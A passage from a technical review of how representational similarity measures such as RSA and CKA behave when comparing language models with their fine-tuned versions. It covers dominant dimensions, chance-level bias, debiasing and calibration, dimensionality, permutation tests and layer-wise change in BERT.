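| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Comparing layer 11 of BERT with the same layer minus one of its 768 dimensions gives a squared correlation of 0.046, which corresponds to an RSA score of only about 0.21. The embedding layers of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet were almost unaffected, with values of 0.999. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

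The scores that Merchant and colleagues computed from cosine similarities in BERT's upper layers may therefore depend largely on one dimension. Such a score could stay high even if the other 767 dimensions changed greatly, or fall sharply if only that one changed.

The dominant dimensions in these models mostly respond to simple properties of the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions take unusual values for full stops and for the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between the first tokens of two inputs was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 between tokens in other positions. They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions. Removing them had almost no effect in the final layers of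 GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT.

Newer models differ widely in how concentrated their variance is. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B, activations peak at only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share.

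### Dominant stimuli

A few unusual stimuli can have the same effect as a dominant coordinate. Suppose 50 of 5,000 stimuli lie far from the rest in both models. About 2% of all pairs then contain one of these stimuli and one ordinary one. If the distances for these pairs are ten standard deviations above the others, two otherwise unrelated models reach a Pearson score of 0.66.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, used CKA to compare all the layers of large image classifiers with one another and found long runs of consecutive layers that appeared almost identical. In these layers, one principal component explained most of the variance, and a small group of images had projections onto it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had little in common except a simple visual feature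 such as background colour.

The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. Plain blue images activated the layers in the first run more strongly than the photographs did. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block of similar layers in all three runs tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

CKA subtracts the average activation, but this does not remove the effect of the dominant images, because they differ from the average. As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, linear CKA approaches the squared cosine between their first components, so the other components have almost no effect on the score.

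The networks with blue and white preferences had dissimilar representations inside these blocks despite sharing an architecture and training data. Similar blocks also appear in fine-tuned text encoders. A base model and its fine-tuned version are more likely than these networks to share their dominant stimuli, which would raise their similarity score. In a language model, first tokens and full stops are obvious candidates for dominant stimuli, and computing the score with and without them is an easy way to check their effect.

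### A comparison of 21 multilingual models

Holmström and colleagues tested whether anisotropy makes similarity measures less useful for language models. They ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They then measured how similarly each model represents the same sentences in different languages.

The researchers' measures included linear CKA between the sentence representations for each pair of languages, and interlingual local overlap, which scores how thoroughly each token's five nearest neighbours mix languages. They also fine-tuned every model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. Across the models, the rank correlation with cross-lingual performance was 0.90 for neighbour overlap and 0.14 for CKA. Neighbour overlap was also the only one of four measures whose correlation held under all their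 controls, including one for model family.

Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's failure to anisotropy. They think a direction shared by all activations inflates the score. But their formula for CKA centres the activations first, so a common offset cannot be the cause.

Adding a coordinate that varies to the two unrelated arrangements above raises their linear CKA from 0.19 to 0.997. In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two components were enough to account for 98% of the variance among tokens at the layer where one of the sharing measures peaked.

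Dominant components explain only part of the result. Qwen3-8B needs two components for the same share and has a CKA score of 0.63. XGLM-4.5B needs 1,702 and OPT-6.7B needs 3,477, yet their CKA scores are similar, at 0.66 and 0.58. The component counts are for individual tokens and the CKA scores are for sentence averages, so the two need not match. CKA may also have failed to detect the relevant property because it compares overall arrangements. Neighbour overlap measures how languages mix locally, which is closer to what the transfer test requires, as Holmström and colleagues acknowledge.

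In a further experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to identify the language of an input from a layer's activations. At many middle layers of models such as Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the two dominant components did no better than chance, while one given all the remaining components, which together hold at most 2% of the variance, was 96 to 99% accurate. If fine-tuning changed how such a layer separates languages, an RSA score based on Euclidean distances might barely change.

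Centring also changed the peak score on the same neighbour measure by an average of 0.003 for individual tokens and 0.043 for sentence averages, where the change reached 0.127 in one model. Results about how an offset affects token activations may therefore not apply to averaged ones.

### How fine-tuning affects dominant directions

A fine-tuned model can inherit dominant directions from the pretrained model, but fine-tuning can also create new ones. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, found that fine-tuning does not necessarily make activations more isotropic. The number of elongated directions, which have unusually large variance, grew dramatically. The pretrained model's groupings by word type and frequency also changed substantially.

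*Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) found that isotropy fell when BERT learned to classify users' requests from a small set of labelled examples. It used the measure

$$I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_i \exp(c \cdot v_i)$$

where $v_i$ are the activations and *c* ranges over a set of directions. A value of 1 means perfect isotropy. Unlike the average cosine, this measure responds to variance as well as to an offset. It fell on every dataset tested.

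New dominant directions would lower an RSA score, because the base model's distances do not reflect them. The effect can be as large as in the earlier example of a single amplified unit.

Holmström and colleagues' results for the BLOOM models suggest that dominant dimensions can be inherited from pretraining or emerge during fine-tuning. At the layers they examined, two components hold 98% of the variance in every BLOOM model with at least 1.1 billion parameters and in the instruction-tuned versions, called BLOOMZ. This is consistent with inheritance, although equal counts do not prove that the directions are the same. In the smallest model, with 560 million parameters, the number of components needed to hold 98% of the variance fell from 20 to two after instruction tuning.

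### Emotion concepts before and after instruction tuning

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions directly and reported the anisotropy of each. The study used 21 concepts: 20 emotions and a neutral category. For each concept, Jeong ran several short passages through a model and averaged the last token's activation over the passages. After subtracting the average over all 21 concepts, Jeong computed the cosine similarity of every pair of concept vectors. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between two models' lists of 210 similarities.

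The analysis used the layer at which each model's concepts were furthest apart on average, so the layer sometimes differed between the two versions of a model.

| Model | Base layer | Tuned layer | Base anisotropy | Tuned anisotropy | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 13 | 0.532 | 0.491 | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 15 | 15 | 0.830 | 0.848 | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 12 | 0.642 | 0.680 | 0.950 |
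| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13 | 11 | 0.854 | 0.808 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 11 | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.918 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 9 | 15 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.190 |

The first five scores average 0.950, not the 0.927 stated in the paper. They are high, but so are the scores between different families. The tuned versions of these five models scored between 0.742 and 0.919 with one another. Instruction tuning changed the arrangement of emotions in Llama 3.2 3B about as much as switching to the much larger Llama 3.1 8B did. The tuned 3B model scored 0.918 with its own base model and 0.919 with the tuned 8B model.

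Jeong suggests that preference training reorganises only representations that are not yet well organised, as in Gemma-3 1B, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on one model. Gemma's base version had similarity scores between 0.17 and 0.25 with all eleven other models. Jeong therefore considers these scores mostly noise, attributes this to the model's anisotropy of 0.997, and recommends treating scores as unreliable when a model's anisotropy is above about 0.95.

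This explanation is incomplete. Jeong measured anisotropy on the raw activations for 20 neutral sentences, but the emotion vectors were centred before the RSA, which removed their common offset. The tuned version of Gemma also exceeds the threshold, at 0.982, yet its RSA scores with the five tuned models from other families are between 0.527 and 0.625.

The spread of the similarities is more informative. The cosines between random directions in *d* dimensions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.03 for Gemma's 1,152 units. Gemma's observed standard deviation is 0.333, the largest of any model in the study and about the same as for random directions in nine dimensions. This suggests that Gemma's emotion vectors vary mainly along a few dominant directions. In the other five families the standard deviation is between 0.093 and 0.130, so a single dominant direction is unlikely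 to explain their high scores.

Numerical error might instead explain the Gemma result. Jeong ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, and the base version of Gemma produced invalid numbers from about layer 12 onward. The values at layer 9 were valid but may have been inaccurate. In this format, representable values near 8,000 are 4 apart, so if an activation has a large offset, rounding can erase small differences between stimuli before centring removes the offset. Jeong acknowledges the problem and suggests repeating the extraction at higher precision.

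The score of 0.190 also compares layer 9 with layer 15, so it mixes the effect of training with the effect of six layers of processing. Comparing layer 9 in both versions would have separated the two. However, the layer choice cannot fully explain the score, since Gemma's base version also has low similarity to every other model.

Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from each model's list of distances and dividing by the list's standard deviation. This changed nothing, because shifting and rescaling the distances doesn't affect Pearson's or Spearman's correlations. A useful correction has to change the activations before the distances are computed, or change the distances non-linearly.

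The study also found that the method of extracting the vectors had a large effect. Jeong compared two procedures in which the tuned models generated text about each emotion. The procedures differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts, layer, token position, chat template and centring method. The similarities from the two procedures correlated at only 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing only the precision of the stored weights, from 16-bit to 8-bit, gave scores of 0.215 and 0.527.

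Those figures call for some caution because the paper describes two of the conditions as identical in one place but reports different results for them, and it gives conflicting descriptions of which condition used which precision. Lower precision can also make a model write different text, which changes the stimuli as well as the arithmetic. Still, scores this low show that comparing base and tuned models requires identical extraction settings.

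### Comparing the remedies

The two unrelated arrangements with a shared coordinate are a simple test of the usual corrections. Their true disagreement is −0.27, but the uncorrected score is 0.995.

| Correction | Pearson score, squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.995 |
| Centring | 0.995 |
| Removing the top principal component of each model | 0.63 |
| Standardising each coordinate | 0.41 |
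| Whitening | undefined |
| Deleting the shared coordinate | −0.27 |

With Euclidean distance, centring has no effect because it does not change the distances. With cosine distance, it makes the problem worse, raising the score from 0.63 to 0.998. Before centring, B and D have the value 0 in the extra coordinate, so the cosine between them depends only on the other two coordinates. After centring, all four stimuli have large values in the extra coordinate, positive for A and C and negative for B and D.

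Real models show a milder version of the same limitation. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* centres activations before its cosine analyses, but the similarity between code and English was still strongly correlated with average code length. The rank correlations reached magnitudes of 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all have equal variance. The shared coordinate still supplies a third of the total variance in the example, but it would supply only 1/768 in a layer of 768 units, so standardising is more effective in practice than the table suggests. The result depends on the choice of axes, so a rotated copy of a layer can give different distances after standardising.

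Removing top components does not depend on the axes, but it may also remove part of the arrangement that the researcher wants to compare. This happens in the second arrangement, where the other coordinates correlate with the shared one and so contribute to the top component. Whitening the activations amounts to using Mahalanobis distance and fails in the same way when there are few stimuli. Here it makes all four stimuli equally far apart, so the distances have no variation to correlate. With more stimuli, whitening is sensitive to noise in the smallest components, as CCA is.

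Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by measuring how well the models' word similarities matched human judgements for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best overall, improving the match in all but BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also had very high variance. Removing the top seven components generally helped but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing the values in each activation with their ranks improved the match in every layer, though often by less than standardising or removing components.

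After correction, the final layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle layers, or better. A few dimensions had caused most of the apparent loss of word meaning near the output. They could also cause an apparent effect of fine-tuning on the upper layers. However, a better match with human judgements does not show that a correction also measures what fine-tuning changed more accurately.

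Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small GPT-2 models on children's stories, three programming languages or machine code, then compared them with brain scans of people reading 243 sentences. The models trained on stories matched the scans best, with a peak score of 0.139. To check the comparison, Parra removed leading components before RSA. After centring, the average peak was 0.075, and removing one, two and three components lowered it to 0.061, 0.057 and 0.042.

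The story models stayed ahead of every other group throughout, but their lead over the best code-trained group shrank from 0.026 after centring to 0.012 after removing three components. Removing three components also affects the models unequally, because the activations of those trained on machine code vary mostly along about three directions, while those of the story models vary along about 26. The study did not compare base models with fine-tuned ones, so it supports the check more than any conclusion about fine-tuning.

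A serious objection to removing dominant directions from a fine-tuned model is that they may be what the model learned. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the elongated directions in fine-tuned models, unlike those in pretrained models, carry essential linguistic knowledge, and that existing methods for increasing isotropy were therefore ineffective after fine-tuning. William Rudman and colleagues also argued in 2023 that dominant dimensions can encode knowledge of the task. If training on film reviews makes sentiment the largest component, removing it deletes the effect the researcher is looking for.

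Standardising each model separately can similarly hide changes made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning amplifies one unit tenfold and changes nothing else, standardising both layers returns their similarity score to 1. A better option is to centre each model on its own average but divide both by the base model's standard deviations. This reduces the influence of dimensions that were dominant before fine-tuning, while those that became dominant during fine-tuning still affect the distances.

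For component removal, the equivalent is to find the leading components in the base model and remove those directions from both models. A large drop in the score after this correction means that the original agreement depended on directions the base model already had. If the score stays low but rises once the researcher removes the fine-tuned model's own leading components, the models differ mainly in directions that training made large. A hypothesis matrix for the task can help show whether those directions carry what the model learned.

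## Dimensionality, sample size and the baseline for a score

A similarity score of 0.84 between a base model and its fine-tuned version can mean close agreement or very little. If the score is linear CKA on 200 stimuli from a layer with 768 units, two unrelated representations could score 0.79. With 5,000 stimuli, they would score only 0.13. RSA scores have a chance level near zero, but they are also hard to interpret, because a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model and can be expected to score well above zero.

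### The chance level of CKA

Suppose two representations *X* and *Y* each have *n* rows and *p* columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^{\top}X$. Each of the $p^2$ entries is a sum of *n* random products, so its expected square is *n*, and the numerator is about $p^2 n$.

In $X^{\top}X$, each of the *p* diagonal entries is about *n*, and their squares add up to $pn^2$. The other entries, roughly $p^2$ of them, have an expected square of *n* and contribute another $p^2 n$. The same holds for $Y^{\top}Y$, so the denominator is about $pn^2 + p^2n$, and

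$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{pn^2 + p^2 n} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

| Units | Stimuli | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 200 | 0.79 |
| 768 | 384 | 0.67 |
| 768 | 5,000 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.45 |

The second row has the dimensions of Gauthier and Levy's study, which used RSA and so avoided the problem.

A real similarity between the models does not remove the bias. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse simulated models whose activations combine a shared random part with a private one. They prove that, for a fixed number of stimuli, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however small the shared part is. Repeating the sums above for their simulation gives

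$$\text{CKA}_{\text{measured}} \approx c + (1 - c)\,\text{CKA}_{\text{true}}, \qquad c = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 768 units, a measured score of 0.84 corresponds to a true value of about 0.82 if there are 5,000 stimuli, but only 0.23 if there are 200.

### Removing the diagonal

The bias comes from comparing each stimulus with itself. To get its numerator, CKA multiplies two tables of inner products, *K* and *L*, entry by entry and adds the products. For random activations, each diagonal entry is a squared length close to *p*, so the *n* diagonal products add up to about $np^2$. The off-diagonal entries are positive as often as negative, so their products cancel on average and the diagonal accounts for the whole numerator.

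RSA excludes the diagonal of each model's distance matrix. Across all possible reorderings of one model's stimuli, each of its distances is paired equally often with each of the other model's distances, so the average correlation is exactly zero at any width. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA scores stayed near zero and did not drift with width, although the main text of their paper predicts a width-dependent baseline for distance-based measures in general.

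Correlating the full square tables, including their zero diagonals, removes this protection. For squared Euclidean distances between random activations with $p$ units and $n$ stimuli, the chance level is then about $p/(2n+p)$, or 0.66 for 768 units and 200 stimuli.

Debiased CKA applies the same remedy to inner products. It first sets the diagonals of *K* and *L* to zero, then centres each table with slightly altered divisors. If *A* is a table with a zero diagonal, its centred off-diagonal entries are

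$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} A_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} A_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. The divisors ensure that every row still adds up to zero without the diagonal. The score is the cosine between the two centred tables. It averages about zero for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested debiased CKA by comparing brain scans of people looking at 720 images with layers of two image classifiers. When they shuffled the scans to break their match with the images, ordinary CKA barely fell, while debiased CKA dropped to about zero. With the scans in the correct order, debiased CKA values were small but showed the expected match between early visual areas and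 early layers.

Ordinary CKA also gave different results for shuffled scans than for random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA responds partly to general structure in brain data. A more specific explanation is the number of dimensions in the data.

### Counting the dimensions in use

A layer with 768 units can vary mostly along a few directions. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along its principal components, the participation ratio is

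$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If *D* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio γ is *D*. Adding a direction with very little variance barely changes it. When fine-tuning amplifies one of 768 equal units tenfold, as in the earlier example, γ falls from 768 to about 70.

The participation ratio takes the place of *p* in the chance level. The average squared length of a centred activation is $\sum_i \lambda_i$, and the inner product of two unrelated stimuli has variance $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. If lengths do not vary much, the same reasoning as before gives, for two unrelated representations with participation ratios $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$,

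$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/\gamma_X)(1 + n/\gamma_Y)}}$$

When two unrelated representations have the same participation ratio $\gamma$, their baseline CKA score is $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$, where $n$ is the number of stimuli. Shuffling the stimuli does not change the participation ratio, which explains why Murphy and colleagues saw so little effect on ordinary CKA. Random numbers have a higher participation ratio than brain scans, so they produce higher scores.

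In language models, estimating the bias from a layer's width can greatly overstate it. A layer with 4,096 units and a participation ratio of 30 has a chance level of 0.03 on 1,000 stimuli, not the 0.80 calculated from its width. The chance level still varies from layer to layer with the participation ratio. With few stimuli, a layer profile of ordinary CKA scores therefore partly reflects how many dimensions each layer uses.

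Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA underestimates similarity when researchers measure only some of the units. For example, two separate random samples of 100 units from one layer with a participation ratio of 100 would score about 0.50 with each other, although the true value is 1. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but anyone with access to a language model's activations can use all the units.

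The participation ratio needs a correction of its own. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), the authors find that the usual estimate is too low when there are few stimuli or few recorded units. With every unit recorded, the relation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{estimated}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

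A layer with a true dimensionality of 200 would appear to have 100 dimensions when measured on 200 stimuli and 192 when measured on 5,000. The corrected estimator averages only over products in which no stimulus appears twice, the same principle that debiased CKA uses.

When vectors are averaged over several sentences, some variation between contexts remains. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that this variation spreads over all directions and inflates the participation ratio. It corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves, averaging each separately and using only the covariance between the halves.

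### When a layer loses dimensions

Fine-tuning a classifier can make its activations for texts of the same class more similar. A sentiment classifier, for example, only has to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so other differences between two favourable reviews are irrelevant to the task. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all texts of a class have the same activation in the last layer. With *C* classes, the activations then vary along at most *C* − 1 dimensions, so those of a two-class sentiment classifier would vary along only one.

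This lowers the similarity score even if nothing has changed places. Imagine that the base layer varies equally along 50 directions, one of which already separates two classes of equal size. Training removes the variation along the other 49. As the number of stimuli grows, linear CKA approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_{\text{tuned}}}{\gamma_{\text{base}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

If the other 49 directions vary normally, RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives a score of 0.10, even though every stimulus keeps its position along the surviving direction. A researcher who saw only the score might conclude that fine-tuning had completely rearranged the stimuli.

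Measuring the participation ratio of both models helps to distinguish lost dimensions from a new arrangement. In this example the ratio falls from 50 to 1, whereas a rearrangement could give the same score with all 50 dimensions intact. A more direct test is to fit a linear regression that predicts the fine-tuned activations from the base activations, and to check its predictions on held-out stimuli. Like the comparison of RSA with CCA described earlier, this shows whether a linear map can account for the change, but it still works when fine-tuning has removed directions. Real fine-tuning may well both remove dimensions and rearrange those that remain.

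*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind outside classification. It fine-tuned a 28-layer language model on time series and measured effective rank, another soft count of dimensions. On text, the average effective rank over layers fell from about 165 to about 25, and the model became worse at predicting text. On time series, the average fell only moderately, and middle layers gained dimensions while early and late ones lost them. The measured effect of the same training run therefore depended heavily on which kind of stimuli was used.

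### Dimensionality through pretraining and post-training

Dimensionality also changes when nobody trains a classifier. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked it in the OLMo and Pythia models, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They used the last token's activation and defined effective rank as

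$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

This measure gives low-variance directions more weight than the participation ratio does. For the layer with one amplified unit, it is about 510, compared with 70 for the participation ratio, so values from the two measures are not interchangeable.

The training loss fell steadily, but effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was warming up, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as the variance concentrated in the largest directions. The pattern appeared in both model families and across intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in pretraining.

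Li and colleagues studied the post-training stages of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation increased its effective rank, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it. This evidence comes from one training recipe, so other models may behave differently. But it means two kinds of post-training could produce the same similarity score while changing dimensionality in opposite directions, which is a good reason to report both the score and the dimensionality.

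A model can still use its lower-variance directions when the count is low. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0% of the questions in a science test correctly. It scored 96.6% without the ten directions with the most variance, and 15.5% with only those ten. Euclidean distances depend mostly on high-variance directions, like the ten whose removal barely changed the test score.

### Shuffling and resampling the stimuli

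The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent data points, but distances are not independent. With 200 stimuli there are 19,900 distances, and each stimulus is part of 199 of them, so one unusual text can shift all 199 at once.

With 200 stimuli and squared Euclidean distances between random activations, the RSA score of two unrelated models has a standard deviation of about 0.035. Treating the distances as independent would give 0.007, which is five times too small. A score of 0.03 would then look highly significant, even though chance alone often produces scores that large.

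A permutation test avoids this error. The researcher shuffles the stimuli of one model, which moves whole rows and columns of its dissimilarity matrix together, and recomputes the score. After *K* shuffles, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K + 1}$$

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses 10,000 shuffles of this kind. It warns against shuffling individual entries, because this destroys the structure of the matrix and makes the test far too easy to pass. The test takes little compute because each shuffle only reorders the existing distances.

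The shuffles also have to account for groups in the data. Tokens from the same sentence share a topic and context, so they are not interchangeable with tokens from other sentences. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations in such cases, for example moving whole groups together.

However, the permutation test is of little use for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because its null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated, which nobody expects. Researchers usually want to know how precise the score is, or whether one layer changed more than another.

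A bootstrap over stimuli draws *n* stimuli at random with replacement, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects how much the score depends on the particular stimuli (*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, 2024). To compare two layers, one should score both on the same draws and take the difference each time. A stimulus drawn twice has a distance of zero from its copy in both models. One must leave out those pairs, because they cause the same problem as including the diagonal.

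Resampling stimuli does not show how much the results would change with another training run. Brain researchers have a similar problem with variation between people, and *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* introduces a bootstrap that resamples people and stimuli together. In a study of fine-tuning, training runs could take the place of people. This requires more than the two or three runs that many researchers can afford, but even a few runs would show whether the variation between them is large.

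### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues turn the permutation test into a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. They shuffle the stimuli at least 200 times and take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and any score that shuffling could easily produce becomes 0. Corrected CKA agrees closely with debiased CKA. The correction changes RSA scores little. With the 200 random stimuli above, τ would be about 0.06 and an RSA score of 0.84 would become 0.83.

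The method also corrects for choosing the best layer. If a researcher compares all layers of two models and reports the highest score, models with more layers are more likely to produce a high score by chance, even if each score is calibrated separately. To correct for this, each shuffle has to apply the same new order to every layer of one model, and the researcher then takes the highest of the resulting scores, as in the real analysis. The same correction is needed if someone uses the 169-score grid described earlier to claim that a fine-tuned layer now matches a different layer of the base model.

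Gröger and colleagues used the correction to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 here, and does not depend on width.

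All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance, so a significance test alone could not have revealed the problem. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same calibration, including the shuffle shared across layers.

### Baselines for a fine-tuning study

Calibration fixes the bottom of the scale. To judge the size of a change, a study needs comparisons that differ from fine-tuning in one respect at a time:

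| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds | Variation from the order of the data and the starting weights of the classifier |
| Base model and the same model trained further on neutral text | The effect of further training of any kind |
| Two base models pretrained from different seeds | Agreement between independently trained models of one design |
| Base model and an untrained network | Agreement that comes from the words and the architecture |
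| Base model and fine-tuned model with shuffled stimuli | Bias from sample size and dimensionality |

The run on neutral text should use the same number of steps and learning rate as the fine-tuning run, since a shorter run may change the model less. A stricter control is to fine-tune on the same texts with random labels, which separates the effect of the task from that of the texts. Klabunde and colleagues trained such models for their *ReSi* benchmark, with five runs for each level of label noise. They checked whether runs at the same noise level were more similar to one another than to runs at other levels, which avoids interpreting the absolute scores.

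The pretraining comparison is easy for BERT, because researchers have released 25 versions pretrained from different seeds. It is much harder for large generative models. Even *ReSi* has only one pretrained version of SmolLM2-1.7B, its largest language model.

The comparison between fine-tuning seeds can also show how much of the change is systematic. Call the base model 0 and two fine-tuned runs A and B. If each run had merely added its own unrelated variation to the base model's distances, the Pearson score between A and B would be the product of their scores with the base model. Any agreement beyond that product is a change the runs share, and the partial correlation measures it:

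$$r_{AB \cdot 0} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{0A}\, r_{0B}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{0A}^2)(1 - r_{0B}^2)}}$$

If two fine-tuning runs each score 0.84 with the base model, they would score about 0.71 (0.84 × 0.84) with each other even if their changes were uncorrelated. If they score 0.95 with each other, the partial correlation controlling for the base model is 0.83, so fine-tuning changed the distances in much the same way both times. If they score 0.72, the partial correlation is 0.05, so almost all of the change is specific to each run. Each run's layer profile against the base model would be the same in both cases.

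Shi and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that has an upper cut-off as well as the lower one mentioned earlier, and counts two representations as fairly similar if they score between 0.8 and 1. These fixed cut-offs don't account for how much two fine-tuning runs differ, or for whether a single amplified unit or shared coordinate determines most of the distances. Chance agreement is not the problem here, because Shi and colleagues' scores come from RSA.

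The finding that the top two layers change most relies on comparing layers with one another, so it can hold without the cut-offs. But a lower score near the output could partly reflect a loss of dimensions or more variation between seeds there, and a single profile is not enough to rule out either.

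## Which layers fine-tuning changes

In most layer profiles of fine-tuned language models, similarity to the pretrained model stays high through the lower and middle layers and falls near the output. Researchers first saw this in BERT and have since found it in generative models with up to 32 billion parameters. The cause is less clear, and a late drop does not show that the model learned its task in the last layers.

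### Three tasks in BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second. In SQuAD, it marks the part of a passage that answers a question. In dependency parsing, it finds the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with pretrained BERT layer by layer, using random tokens from Wikipedia sentences and the RSA settings described earlier.

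Similarity to the base version fell towards the output in all three fine-tuned models, but the decline began at different layers. The MNLI model still scored 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to its base version through layer 7, then its score dropped steeply. The parsing model began to differ from its base version at layer 4 or 5.

The 0.84 may be unreliable because it comes from layer 11, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single dimension determines almost all cosine similarities. The ranking of the tasks could also depend on which tokens were sampled. The MNLI classifier uses only the marker token at the front, while SQuAD and parsing require a score for every token. A random sample of tokens might therefore show less change under MNLI even if training had altered the weights just as much.

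Freezing experiments avoid the problem of choosing tokens because they measure task performance. Merchant and colleagues froze the embeddings and the bottom layers, trained the rest, and repeated this with progressively more layers frozen. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance fell clearly once three or fewer layers could still change, and parsing performance fell sooner than either. RSA gives the same order of tasks, so the choice of tokens cannot fully explain that order.

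They also removed the upper layers to test how many layers each task needs. MNLI came close to the full model's accuracy with three layers and SQuAD with five, though a figure caption in the paper puts both closer to six. Parsing needed more. These results also fit the RSA ordering, but they are weaker evidence about where change happens, because a shortened model has no upper layers to change.

The third check used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from frozen activations. Across eight properties, fine-tuning lowered the probes' F1 scores by at most 2.9 points and usually by less than 1. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. A network with random weights lost at least 6 points on every property. Most of the linguistic information was therefore still available in layers whose geometry had changed. This is consistent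 with the RSA results, because a trained probe can adapt to stretched or mixed directions that lower an RSA score. The two methods also agreed on the depth of the changes where their tests overlapped. After the model was fine-tuned on parsing, a probe for syntax trees improved from layer 5 onwards, which is about where the RSA profile begins to fall.

The models changed more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia. Memorisation does not explain this, because the scores were much the same for training examples and held-out ones. Subject matter does not explain it either, at least for SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. SQuAD inputs differ from ordinary Wikipedia text because they include a question, and Merchant and colleagues found a similar trend when they used the question alone.

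### Other measures of the same change

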